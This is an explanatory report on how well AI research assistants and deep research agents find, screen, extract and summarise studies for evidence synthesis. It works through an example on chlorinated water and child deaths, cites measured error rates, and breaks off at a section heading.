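# The reliability of AI research assistants in synthesising evidence

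## What evidence synthesis involves and how AI systems do it

Evidence synthesis means answering a question by finding, appraising and combining the existing studies on it. People who write medical guidelines, set aid budgets and design government programmes use it because the research on most practical questions is spread across more papers than they have time to read. The most formal kind is the systematic review, in which a team sets out its methods in a protocol and then follows them to search for, select, appraise and combine studies. Cochrane, an international network founded in 1993, is the largest producer of systematic reviews in health care. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024).

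AI research assistants offer the same kind of answer much faster. They run on large language models, which are programs that generate text after training on vast amounts of it, and they can search for studies, read them and write a conclusion with citations. The most autonomous assistants are called deep research agents, and *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they typically work for 5 to 30 minutes. A review is AI-assisted if people check or share the work, and AI-only if no step involves human judgement. The value of either kind depends on what happens at each step, and the steps are easiest to see in a review done by people.

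### Why one study is rarely enough

Chlorine inactivates many of the germs that cause diarrhoea, which kills many young children in poor countries, so chlorinating drinking water ought to save lives. Testing this directly is hard because most children in a trial survive whatever water they drink, so a trial needs a very large number of families before a difference in deaths can be distinguished from chance. Researchers have therefore designed most of their trials to measure diarrhoea reported by caregivers. In *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) assembled 15 randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, with 25,300 participants in total. Only three of the 15 showed a clear reduction in deaths on their own.

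A single study can also overstate a benefit. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues, 2021) reported that four years of free chlorine in rural Kenya cut deaths among under-fives by 63%. The absolute drop was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) from 0.3 to 2.5 points, so the data are consistent with either a modest or a very large benefit. The charity evaluator GiveWell left the study out of the main estimate in *Water Quality Interventions* (2022) because the effect looked implausibly large. An official who read only the Kenyan paper would expect more than twice the benefit that the pooled trials support.

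### What a reviewer does

Evidence synthesis starts with a specific question. "Does chlorination work?" is too broad, so reviewers of interventions specify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). For Malawi, the question might concern children under five in households without safe water (population), chlorine dispensers at the well (intervention), the water those households drink now (comparison) and death from any cause (outcome). Changing any of these can change which studies count.

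Reviewers are supposed to fix the question and the methods before they know the results. In *Starting a review*, another chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) explain that knowing the evidence beforehand can influence which studies a team includes and which outcomes it compares. Reviewers do not always follow this order. GiveWell points out that Kremer's team created its public registration in July 2020, after its initial searches and analyses.

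The next step is to search for studies. Kremer's team took the trials from two earlier reviews and searched four databases for newer ones, which produced 1,485 records. Even a careful search can be incomplete. Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024), in *Evaluation 1 of "Water Treatment and Child Mortality"*, observe that economists and epidemiologists both run trials of this kind, that searches across disciplines can miss studies, and that an earlier version of the review omitted several trials.

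The team narrowed the 1,485 records to 82 papers, read those in full, and kept the 52 trials that met its criteria. Two people independently made these decisions and extracted the data. Cochrane requires this for publication and refuses any review proposed by a single person, because a second person catches some of the first person's mistakes.

Extraction, the copying of results out of each study, was unusual here because most of the 52 trials had never published data on deaths, so the team wrote to the researchers. Twenty-five replied that they had not collected the data or no longer had them, nine did not answer, and one had died. That left 17 trials, of which the main analysis dropped two because of contamination in their control groups. A person or AI system working only from published reports would have had just the five trials that had reported deaths when the project began, and chance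 could explain the result from those five alone.

Reviewers also assess how each study's design might have distorted its result. Participants were unaware of which water they had in only one of the 15 trials. This is a serious weakness when the outcome is diarrhoea reported by caregivers, but it matters much less for deaths, because a visitor can easily verify whether a child is alive.

A meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies, compares treated and untreated children within each trial and then averages the comparisons, giving more weight to the more informative trials. The usual measure is the odds ratio, which is the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) in the treated group divided by the same odds in the control group. Kremer's team arrived at an odds ratio of 0.72, or 28% lower odds, using a model that allowed the true effect to vary from trial to trial instead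 of assuming one effect everywhere. Adding up the raw totals, 170 deaths among 11,701 treated children and 339 among 13,599 controls, gives a misleading odds ratio of about 0.58, or 42% lower odds. The trials ran for different lengths of time in places with different death rates, and some did not split children evenly between the groups, so the totals mix those differences with the effect of the water treatment.

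The last step is to state a conclusion and its limits. In a later version of the same review, Kremer and colleagues pooled 18 trials and estimated the reduction in the odds of death at 24% (interval 7% to 37%) by one statistical method and 27% (5% to 48%) by another. These estimates are averages over many settings, and the uncertainty for one new setting is much wider. For that case, the January 2023 version gave an expected odds ratio of 0.75 with an interval from 0.29 to 1.50, which ranges from a large benefit to harm. Cochrane's reviewers would also rate the certainty of the evidence.

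### Sources that do not match

Other careful reviewers have reached different estimates. GiveWell included only the five trials that tested chlorine without filters or similar additions and followed children for at least a year. It estimated a 14% reduction in deaths, with an interval from a 32% reduction to a 10% increase. *Impact on childhood mortality of interventions to improve drinking water* had a wider scope, covering sanitation and hygiene and including 11 non-randomised studies, and found 17% lower odds of death. These results don't refute each other, because the reviewers asked different questions.

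GiveWell also looked beyond trials, and its analysis is a fair example of the mix of evidence that a real question involves. Official disease statistics attribute about 14.5% of under-five deaths in the poorest countries to gut infections, and an earlier Cochrane review found that chlorine cuts diarrhoea by 23%. Multiplying these figures implies that chlorination should prevent only 3.3% of under-five deaths, about a quarter of what the five trials suggest. Observational studies, in which researchers compare places or periods without assigning anyone to a treatment, offer a partial explanation for the gap. When American and European cities cleaned up their water a century ago, deaths from respiratory disease seem to have fallen too. But those cities had different diseases, death rates and waterworks from rural Malawi today. GiveWell settled on an estimate of 6% to 11%, depending on the programme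 and location, and said it was very uncertain.

Besides the studies, the evidence also includes agency reports, charity web pages and press summaries, written in different years for different readers. Three terms help describe what can go wrong in synthesising all of this material.

Heterogeneity means differences between studies, beyond chance, in population, place, intervention, method or result. Of Kremer's 15 trials, 12 involved chlorine, two tested filters and one tested spring protection; some also included storage vessels or handwashing lessons. "The effect of water treatment" is an average over all of these.

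A boundary condition is a condition under which a finding was obtained and outside which it may not hold. For example, chlorine protects only people who use it. *Following the evidence, even when it's hard*, published in 2026 by Evidence Action, a charity that runs chlorine dispensers, reports that about 70% fewer people in Uganda and Malawi had detectable chlorine in their water than the charity's monitoring had indicated. The charity is closing its dispenser programme in Malawi. This does not make the chlorine trials wrong, because their results depended on a condition that was not met there.

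Overgeneralisation means making a claim broader than the evidence supports. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action says on its web page *Chlorine Dispensers for Safe Water in Kenya* that a 2023 study found that "chlorinated water treatment reduced child mortality by 25 percent". Kremer and colleagues gave the same figure in January 2023, but as a prediction for a new programme, and it covered all kinds of water treatment. For the chlorine trials alone, they estimated a 31% reduction, with an interval that just included no effect. People made this error, and an AI system that reads the page will find it already in the source.

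### Types of tool

Several kinds of software now do parts of this work, and they differ enough that a test of one kind provides little evidence about another.

| Type | What it draws on | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | The model's training, sometimes with one quick web search | Short answers, a first look at a topic |
| Academic research assistant, such as Elicit or Undermind | Databases of scholarly papers | Finding and ranking papers, tables of claims and evidence |
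| Systematic review software | Records that reviewers import from databases | Managing references, ranking abstracts for people to screen |
| Deep research agent, such as OpenAI's Deep Research | Many rounds of search on the open web, sometimes the user's files | A long report with citations |

The categories overlap, since some academic assistants now run long iterative searches. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* (2025), the librarian Aaron Tay explains why these assistants rarely invent references. A tool with its own database can have the model cite a paper by an identification number and then check automatically that the number exists. An agent searching the open web has no closed list to check against. But the check does not test what Tay calls source faithfulness, which is whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

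In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried three of the four types (all but the deep research agent) on 19 evidence products for the UK's foreign ministry between October 2024 and April 2025. Researchers used the chat tool mainly to familiarise themselves with the topic and clarify the query. They used the academic assistant as often for searching and screening as for those tasks. They found all the tools less useful for judging the quality of sources and for writing. Only one product used the systematic review software, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about that type, and the tools themselves have since changed a lot.

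### A deep research agent at work

Suppose a user asks a deep research agent whether chlorinating drinking water reduces child deaths in Malawi. The agent would typically break the task into intermediate goals, run web queries, examine sources and write a response with citations, according to *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training such agents. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the agent as having only three possible actions: search, fetch a page, and stop. The language model picks an action, receives the result and picks again, and the agent can lose information each time it repeats this loop.

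The agent begins with a plan. It may ask the user to clarify the question before dividing the task, perhaps into the effect on deaths, the Malawian evidence and the ways of delivering chlorine. In some systems, a lead agent hands these parts to several sub-agents that search in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes this arrangement in one commercial product. The plan leaves out whatever the user had in mind but did not type, such as whether the decision concerns dispensers or piped water, or whether fewer cases of diarrhoea would count as success. Unlike with a protocol, the agent can revise the plan after seeing results, which helps it find things but reintroduces the risks that reviewers invented protocols to reduce.

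The agent then runs search queries. Each search returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets, and the agent doesn't see results below the cut-off. It also misses deaths that researchers recorded but never published, and often papers behind a paywall. The January 2023 version of Kremer's review uses a search that ended in April 2020, so an agent that finds it and stops will miss newer trials, such as the one in *In-line chlorination for drinking water in rural Odisha, India* (Lowe, Prathap and colleagues, 2026), where a device doses the water in the pipe. Agents often stop too soon. Yu and colleagues examined an agent running GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on 100 hard fact-finding tasks. They judged that it quit before it had enough evidence in 20 tasks and relied on snippets without opening the pages in about 20, though these groups may overlap.

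The agent then fetches and reads sources, which for this question might include the abstract of Kremer's review, GiveWell's analysis and J-PAL's *Protect children's health with safer drinking water with chlorine*, a policy summary from a research network on poverty. The summary says that water treatment can lower the odds of death by "about one-quarter (24 to 27 percent)". Those two figures are the central estimates of two statistical methods, though a quick reader could mistake them for a narrow margin of error. The real intervals are several times wider and appear only in the review. All three pages rely on versions of one meta-analysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. J-PAL's page does add a finding missing from the abstract, that charging even very small prices for chlorine sharply reduced demand in Kenya and Malawi.

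Whether that detail survives depends on the agent's notes. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long search exceeds this limit. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of its own research agent, which saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes other common remedies. One is compaction, in which the model summarises everything so far and continues from the summary alone. Another is to use sub-agents, which may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If a sub-agent reads 40,000 tokens and sends back 1,500, the lead agent receives less than 4% of the original length. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction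 can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes an agent that discards its entire context at a set length and begins the loop again.

Human reviewers also condense what they read, but they follow a protocol that specifies in advance which details to record. An agent summarises whatever seems relevant at the time. "Chlorine cuts child deaths by about a quarter" is a reasonable note on the abstract, but it omits the filters, the springs, the interval around the estimate and the fact that the estimate is an average.

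Finally, the model writes the report from the question and the notes it has kept. The report can be flawed even when the notes are good. Yu and colleagues examined 100 research tasks on each of two agent frameworks, looking for three faults: overlooking contradictions between sources or relying too heavily on one of them, filling gaps with unsupported material, and drifting away from the request. The framework running GPT-5 had none of these faults in 44 tasks and drifted in 51. The one running Step-3.5-Flash had none in only 13 and filled gaps in 80. The counts are rough because GPT-5 also did the grading, using categories that people had drawn up. Because each framework ran a different model, it is hard to tell whether the design or the model caused the faults. Still, the contrast suggests that agents with the same basic tools can fail in quite different ways.

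The agent might write that chlorination reduces child deaths in Malawi by 25%. Or it might write that water treatment lowered the odds of death by about a quarter on average across trials in low- and middle-income countries, and that dispensers in Malawi have reached far fewer users than their operator believed. Both versions could cite Kremer's review for the number, and a reader who checked would find a similar number there.

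### What it means to trust a synthesis

For decisions, trusting a system means relying on it only as far as its measured accuracy and the available checks justify. Such trust applies to a specific task, not to a whole product. A test of whether citations support their sentences doesn't measure whether the agent found the right studies, and a sentence can accurately reflect a source that is itself mistaken. Tay recommends academic research tools for getting oriented in an unfamiliar field, where a few wrong sentences do limited harm because the user will read the papers anyway. An error can do more harm when a ministry takes a percentage from one of these tools' reports and puts it into a budget without reading the papers.

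A check is useful only if it can catch the error in question. Evidence Action had supervisors phone 5% to 10% of the households in its surveys, analysed the locations and times of interviews, and investigated outliers. These checks tested whether staff had followed the procedure, but the error was in the lists of households. The volunteers who promoted the dispensers had supplied those lists, which left out many people who did not use the dispensers. The surveys therefore passed the checks even though the figures were badly wrong.

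## Finding studies and extracting their results

A synthesis can miss a relevant study because the search fails to retrieve it or because someone rejects it during screening, which usually begins with only the title and abstract. Careful reading and correct statistics cannot make up for the missing study. In an extraction error, the study is included, but the synthesis records the wrong result, or the right result for the wrong group of people.

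Tests of searching and screening mostly report recall, or sensitivity, which is the share of eligible studies that a tool or person finds. At 90% recall, one eligible study in ten is missing. Precision is the share of selected studies that are eligible.

### Searching

Early AI tools were very poor at searching. Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, reviewed 19 comparisons of AI and human work that had appeared by January 2025. In the three that tested searching, the AI tools missed 68% to 96% of the studies that people had found, with a median of 91%. Designing the searches was faster with AI in the one comparison that recorded time, taking 5 to 57 minutes instead of 644.

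Chatbots of that period also invented references. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then looked up all 636 references. They found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those cited by GPT-4 did not exist. The problem was smaller but still present two years later, when *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) counted five invented articles from ChatGPT-4o and 15 from Grok 3 in a test with 93 questions. Academic research assistants seldom invent references, and their main weakness is failing to find papers that do exist.

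Elicit, an academic AI assistant, takes a user's question and selects the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant from Semantic Scholar, a free index. It then screens them against written criteria, which the user can edit. Lau and Golder tested Elicit in February and March 2025 for *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025). They gave it the questions from four recent reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies on average, ranging from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment. The original reviewers' searches had found 94.5%.

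About 42% of the studies Elicit selected were eligible, compared with under 8% of the records from the original searches. This comparison is slightly unfair to the human reviewers, because Elicit had already screened its list and they had not yet screened theirs. Still, a list that is nearly half relevant is useful to someone who wants a few good papers on a topic, though much less so to someone who needs all of them.

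Across the four reviews, Elicit missed 125 studies that the original reviewers had included. It rejected 34 of these during screening, and the other 91 were not in the 500. Semantic Scholar indexed 76 of those 91, and 51 of the 76 were free to read. Elicit therefore missed most of the 91 because it ranked them too low, and only a minority because of gaps in the index or paywalls. Asking the same question in several different ways might recover some of these papers, though Lau and Golder did not test this.

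People miss studies too. Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed. The 94.5% figure accounts for these but not for studies that both missed, so it is probably too high. Another estimate comes from the 81 eligible studies that Elicit found in total, of which the original reviewers had found 70, or 86%. If those 81 were representative of all eligible studies, the human searches missed about one in seven. The true share may be higher, since prominent studies are likely to turn up in both searches.

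Elicit has changed since early 2025, but other tools also have high precision and low recall. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026), a review of research on automating medical guidelines, describes a tool that searches by meaning instead of exact words. About 88% of what it returned was relevant, but it found only 40% of the relevant material. The review also concludes that language models can write usable search queries but are not yet reliable enough to search or screen studies alone.

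### Different results from the same question

Running the same query twice in the same database returns the same records, apart from any added or corrected in between. Tay, in *Better AI Search Rubrics*, considers this crucial for a systematic review, because readers need to know what the team searched and whether they could repeat the search.

AI search tools often give different results each time. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) tested four widely available tools in 16 runs, recording up to 20 results from each run and comparing them with a set of studies that a librarian had assembled from three databases. Plain-language requests often returned too few results, and these overlapped little with the librarian's set. Boolean queries, which join search terms with AND and OR, worked better and left a clearer record of the search, but the results still varied between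 runs. Even when every reference in a list is real and correctly cited, the next run may produce a different list.

Deep research agents have another source of variation, because each query determines what the agent reads and therefore what it searches for next. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, ran an agent five times on each question and measured how similar its queries were across runs, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). On BrowseComp, a set of hard fact-finding questions, similarity fell from 0.53 in the first round of searching to 0.16 by the third. On two other sets of questions, it stayed above 0.54. The runs diverged most where several lines of inquiry looked plausible at the start, and about 78% of the failures on BrowseComp began with a poor choice of direction.

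These were general web questions with definite answers, so the numbers don't apply to literature reviews, but the mechanism probably does. An agent that begins a search on water treatment with "chlorine dispensers" will read different papers than one that begins with "point-of-use disinfection", and so pick up different vocabulary.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by making the agent explore up to five directions before choosing one. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 46.7% to 60.0%. Taking the most common answer from five separate runs gave 56.7%. Voting is the wrong method for a literature search, however, because a study that only one run found may still be eligible. It is safer to combine the lists from all the runs and screen every study on them. A user who runs the agent only once cannot tell how many studies further runs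 would have added.

### Paywalls, languages and poorer countries

Repeating a search won't give a user access to studies that are behind a paywall, in a language the search ignores, or in a journal the database doesn't cover. Research from poorer countries often appears in local journals and agency reports, so each of these barriers can affect it more than research from rich countries.

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) introduces AgentSLR, a system for testing how well language models screen papers and extract data on dangerous infectious diseases such as Ebola and Lassa fever. Its developers compared the models' work with reviews by epidemiologists at Imperial College London. The epidemiologists had collected 60,233 records, but AgentSLR could obtain the full text through open sources and match it to the epidemiologists'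 decisions for only 27% of them. This share ranged from 17% to 51% across diseases.

The developers also fetched 1,004 paywalled papers by hand, and the system performed about as well on a sample of these as on the free ones. But an AI-only review would lack the paywalled papers, and its conclusion would be wrong if their findings differed from the rest. A careful human team normally reports how many papers it could not obtain. The blogger thecognitivepsychologist, in *What you see is all there is*, complains that deep research reports don't do this and present a partial picture as if it were complete.

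AgentSLR also used English-only criteria. The largest Ebola outbreak in history began in Guinea, where the official language is French, so a review restricted to English could miss local reports from there. Current language models can read French, and a team could remove this restriction by changing the model's instructions. Human teams often impose the same limit. Lau and Golder checked the vaping reviews that only Elicit had selected and ruled out three for not being available in English.

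AI search tools that draw on a broad index can also find studies in journals that the two main medical databases, MEDLINE and Embase, leave out. In the fertility review, Elicit found four eligible trials that the original search had missed, and neither database had indexed any of them. It is unclear how these gains and losses balance out for poorer countries. Lau and Golder reported missed studies by topic and AgentSLR's developers reported coverage by disease, but neither breakdown shows which countries' evidence was missed.

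### Screening

Wrongly excluding a relevant paper does more damage than wrongly including an irrelevant one, because someone will probably notice the irrelevant paper later, while a rejected paper is usually never looked at again. In the early tests that Clark and colleagues reviewed, AI tools wrongly excluded between 1% and 83% of the relevant records, with a median of 28%. They wrongly included between 0% and 29% of the irrelevant ones, with a median of 10%. Some of these results were probably too favourable, since many testers already knew the right answers or had adjusted their instructions until the tool did well.

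Later results are better. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) tested three models on the titles and abstracts from five reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, while Qwen 2.5 kept 77% to 89%. The smallest review had only 20 eligible studies, so each missed study lowered its recall by five percentage points. All three models were already old when the results came out.

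AgentSLR compared three ways of screening studies with one model, gpt-oss-120b. When the model screened abstracts first and then full papers, as human teams do, it kept 81% of the studies that the epidemiologists had included. It kept 92% when people screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full papers, and 89% when the model skipped the abstracts and screened the full papers directly. This suggests that the abstract stage was the weak point, probably because many abstracts don't mention the data that the criteria require. Skipping that stage let more irrelevant papers through, made screening take 2.3 times as long, and raised the cost of converting papers into readable text from about $37 to $303.

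Elicit made the same kind of mistake. It rejected several eligible studies because their abstracts did not make clear the participants' ages, the country or the year of publication. A human reviewer would normally keep such a record until they had read the full paper. Elicit also excluded a breast reconstruction study that met every criterion, because it scored exactly 4.8 and the cut-off required a higher score. It included nine physical activity papers from before 2015, which the criteria explicitly ruled out.

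Researchers have measured human screening more carefully than human searching. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, in which a single reviewer reading abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, while two reviewers working independently missed 3%. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt and colleagues, 2019) drew on four evaluations covering 23 rounds of screening by individual reviewers. The median share of studies missed was 5%, with a range of 0% to 58%. Waffenschmidt's team excluded evaluations of students and people without screening experience, which may partly explain why this median was lower than the trial's 13% average.

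Volunteers screen records reasonably well with little training. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* (2026), a review of a psychological treatment, volunteers from Cochrane's online crowd screened 10,198 records and kept 109 of the 123 eligible studies (89%). The review team attributed some of the missed studies to its training module, which contained only five practice records.

On these figures, a good AI screener misses roughly as many studies as one person working alone, and more than two people do when they screen independently. The comparison is loose because each test used different reviews, and some reviews are much easier to screen than others. AI screeners may also be less accurate in everyday use than in the tests. *Batch Size Effects on Mid-2025 State-of-the-Art Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that most of the tests gave the model one abstract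 at a time. This is impractical for someone screening thousands of abstracts in an ordinary chat window, who will tend to paste in many at once.

Missing studies don't always change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* mentions two earlier projects that checked this. In one, having one person do the screening did not change the conclusions. In the other, it changed them substantially in three of six cases. The effect depends on which studies are missed as well as how many.

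### What a missing tenth does to a pooled result

In a hypothetical example, researchers have run 20 equally large trials of a water treatment, 18 in East Africa and two in West Africa. Every East African trial found 30% fewer cases of diarrhoea (a risk ratio of 0.70), and both West African trials found no effect (a risk ratio of 1.00).

Meta-analysts average the logarithms of such ratios and then convert the result back. With all 20 trials, the average is (18 × ln 0.70 + 2 × ln 1.00) / 20 = −0.321, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.725, or 27% fewer cases. Now suppose that a search misses two of the 20 trials. If each trial is equally likely to be missing, there are three possible outcomes:

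| Trials missed | Probability | Pooled reduction | West African trials left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two East African | 80.5% | 27% | 2 |
| One from each region | 18.9% | 29% | 1 |
| Two West African | 0.5% | 30% | 0 |

Missing trials at random does little harm here. The pooled result barely changes, the margin of error grows by about 5% because fewer trials are included, and the reader almost always sees at least one trial in which the treatment failed.

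Suppose instead that both West African trials appeared in French-language journals that the tool doesn't search. The outcome in the last row, which has a probability of one in 190 if the misses are random, would then be certain. Recall would be 90% whether or not the misses were random. The pooled reduction rises only from 27% to 30%, so someone who checked the tool against a complete review might conclude that it had done well.

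The synthesis would mislead an official in Senegal, because it would report a 30% reduction when the only trials from that region had found none. The evidence would also look stronger without those two trials, because the remaining ones all agree and nothing in them suggests that the effect might depend on the place.

The pooled figure can move much further if the missing trials are large. If the two West African trials together carried 40% of the weight, the full set would show a 19% reduction, and omitting them would raise the estimated reduction to 30%. Recall would still be 90%, because it counts all trials equally, whatever their size. Readers therefore need to know which regions and how many participants a search left out, as well as how many studies it found, to judge it.

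### Extracting results

In the early tests that Clark and colleagues reviewed, AI tools got 4% to 31% of the extracted items wrong, with a median of 14%. They did well on simple facts such as the year, country and number of participants, but worse on the description of the intervention and on the outcomes, which matter most for the conclusion.

The error rate depends heavily on whether omissions count as errors. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's extractions of seven items from each of 20 randomised trials with summaries that one trained reviewer had written and another had checked. Only 4.3% of Elicit's entries were wrong or contradicted the human summary, but another 45.7% left out something important, so counting omissions raises the error rate from about 4% to 50%. Elicit's entry on the effects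 of the intervention was incomplete for 19 of the 20 trials.

The team ran this test in August and September 2024, when Elicit could not extract information from figures. Elicit has since improved its extraction from tables. The task still seems hard for newer language models, judging by the results from AgentSLR. Its developers had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, extract data that the epidemiologists had already extracted by hand. They used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's entries that match the human ones) and recall (the share of the human entries that the model reproduces). No model's average F1 was higher than 0.67, the score a model would get with two-thirds precision and two-thirds recall.

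Average scores varied more between kinds of data than between models. GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 on the details of outbreaks, but no model reached 0.60 on disease parameters, such as the share of patients who die or the number of people each patient infects. Papers often report these separately by age, place or severity, so the model has to match each number to the right group. Recognising that a paper contained relevant data was easier, with average scores from 0.72 to 0.80. More expensive models were not reliably better. Running GPT-5.2 cost about $1,348 per disease and gpt-oss-120b about $14, but their average scores across all the steps were almost the same.

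Six epidemiologists also checked a sample of gpt-oss-120b's output against the original papers. Where the model had been right to extract something, they judged 77% to 83% of the details to be accurate. But gpt-oss-120b also extracted a lot of irrelevant material. For mathematical models of how a disease spreads, only 40% of what it flagged was relevant.

One recurring mistake was to record a result that a paper cited from earlier work as the paper's own finding. This is easy to overlook because someone who checks only whether the number appears in the paper will find it there. For example, a new trial of chlorination might mention in its introduction that the Kenyan study found a 63% reduction in child deaths. If the tool records that as the new trial's result, the synthesis counts the Kenyan study twice and omits the new trial's actual finding.

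Human reviewers also make extraction errors, but a comparable rate for them is harder to establish. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (2026) warns that missing or wrong entries can survive into the final analysis even when two people extract the data and settle their differences. In 29.3% of Bianchi and colleagues' comparisons, Elicit recorded correct information that the human summary lacked, although the reviewers may have had no reason to include some of it.

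Most tests use human extraction as the answer key, so they count an AI error whenever the AI system is right and the reviewer is wrong. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) notes that several other studies let language models assess their own output, which can undercount AI errors. The six epidemiologists avoided both problems by going back to the papers. This takes much longer, which is probably why they checked only a sample.

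## How summaries drop the limits on a finding

A synthesis can include the right studies and numbers and still mislead through the way it words each result. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* contrasts two versions of a news headline, "Exercise helps teens quit smoking" and "Exercise helps some teens quit smoking". Only the second allows for teenagers whom exercise does not help.

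The shorter headline is a generic, a statement about a whole category without a qualifier such as "some", "most" or "75%". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models keep the limits on a finding when they summarise research. They looked for generics and two other ways that summaries broaden a finding.

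### Three ways to broaden a claim

A model can turn a result about particular patients into a general claim. One trial in the sample concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes. The conclusion also gave the weekly doses, listed the other drugs the patients were taking, and reported no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This summary left out the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period. It also called the drug safe, although the original conclusion did not mention safety.

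Changing a claim from past to present tense also broadens it. A study of women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". ChatGPT-4o wrote that "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk". The present tense extends the finding from the women in the study to other women. Peters and Chin-Yee present this example as a change of tense, but the summary also presented an association as a cause, which is arguably the worse error.

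Finally, a summary can turn a description into a recommendation. One paper reported that its results supported using the Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for them. A recommendation needs more support than the result alone, because it also depends on costs, harms and alternatives. This change was rare. When older models were simply asked for a summary, they made this change in 1.5% to 3% of cases, whereas they introduced generics in 6.5% to 26.5%.

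### What the study found

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They chose four of the models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical papers. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals covering many sciences, such as *Nature* and *Science*.

Two coders classified each text as restricted or generalised. A text counted as generalised if it contained at least one broad claim of any of the three types. A third coder classified 100 of the texts without knowing which were summaries, and mostly agreed with the other two.

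The team used three prompts. The first asked only for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. 20% of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
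|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

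The paper's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These numbers are each model's share of broad summaries minus the 20% of abstracts that were already broad. The lowest is for DeepSeek with the plain prompt (46 minus 20), and the highest is for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt (93 minus 20).

The subtraction understates the risk that a summary will broaden a carefully worded abstract, because an abstract that is already broad cannot count as broadened. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted abstracts (60%) and narrowed only three of the 20 broad ones.

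The Claude models did best, and none of them differed significantly from the original abstracts. This is weaker evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than it seems, because its result was almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among the six models that broadened claims significantly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 40 broad summaries out of 100 (p = 0.064, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance), and ChatGPT-4.5 wrote 41 (p = 0.047). Neither result meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 given in the paper's methods. The share of broad summaries rose with each Claude version, from 19% to 31% to 40%.

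The results depend heavily on how cautious the originals were. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had broad conclusions, but 88 of the 100 from the other journals did. With the plain prompt, the four older models wrote broad conclusions for 83 to 91 of those 100, almost no change. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts, and other fields may leave models more or less room to broaden a claim. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), which used a language model to rate abstracts, found the strongest claims in the formal sciences and the weakest in the humanities and social sciences.

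### Why 4.85 does not mean "five times as likely"

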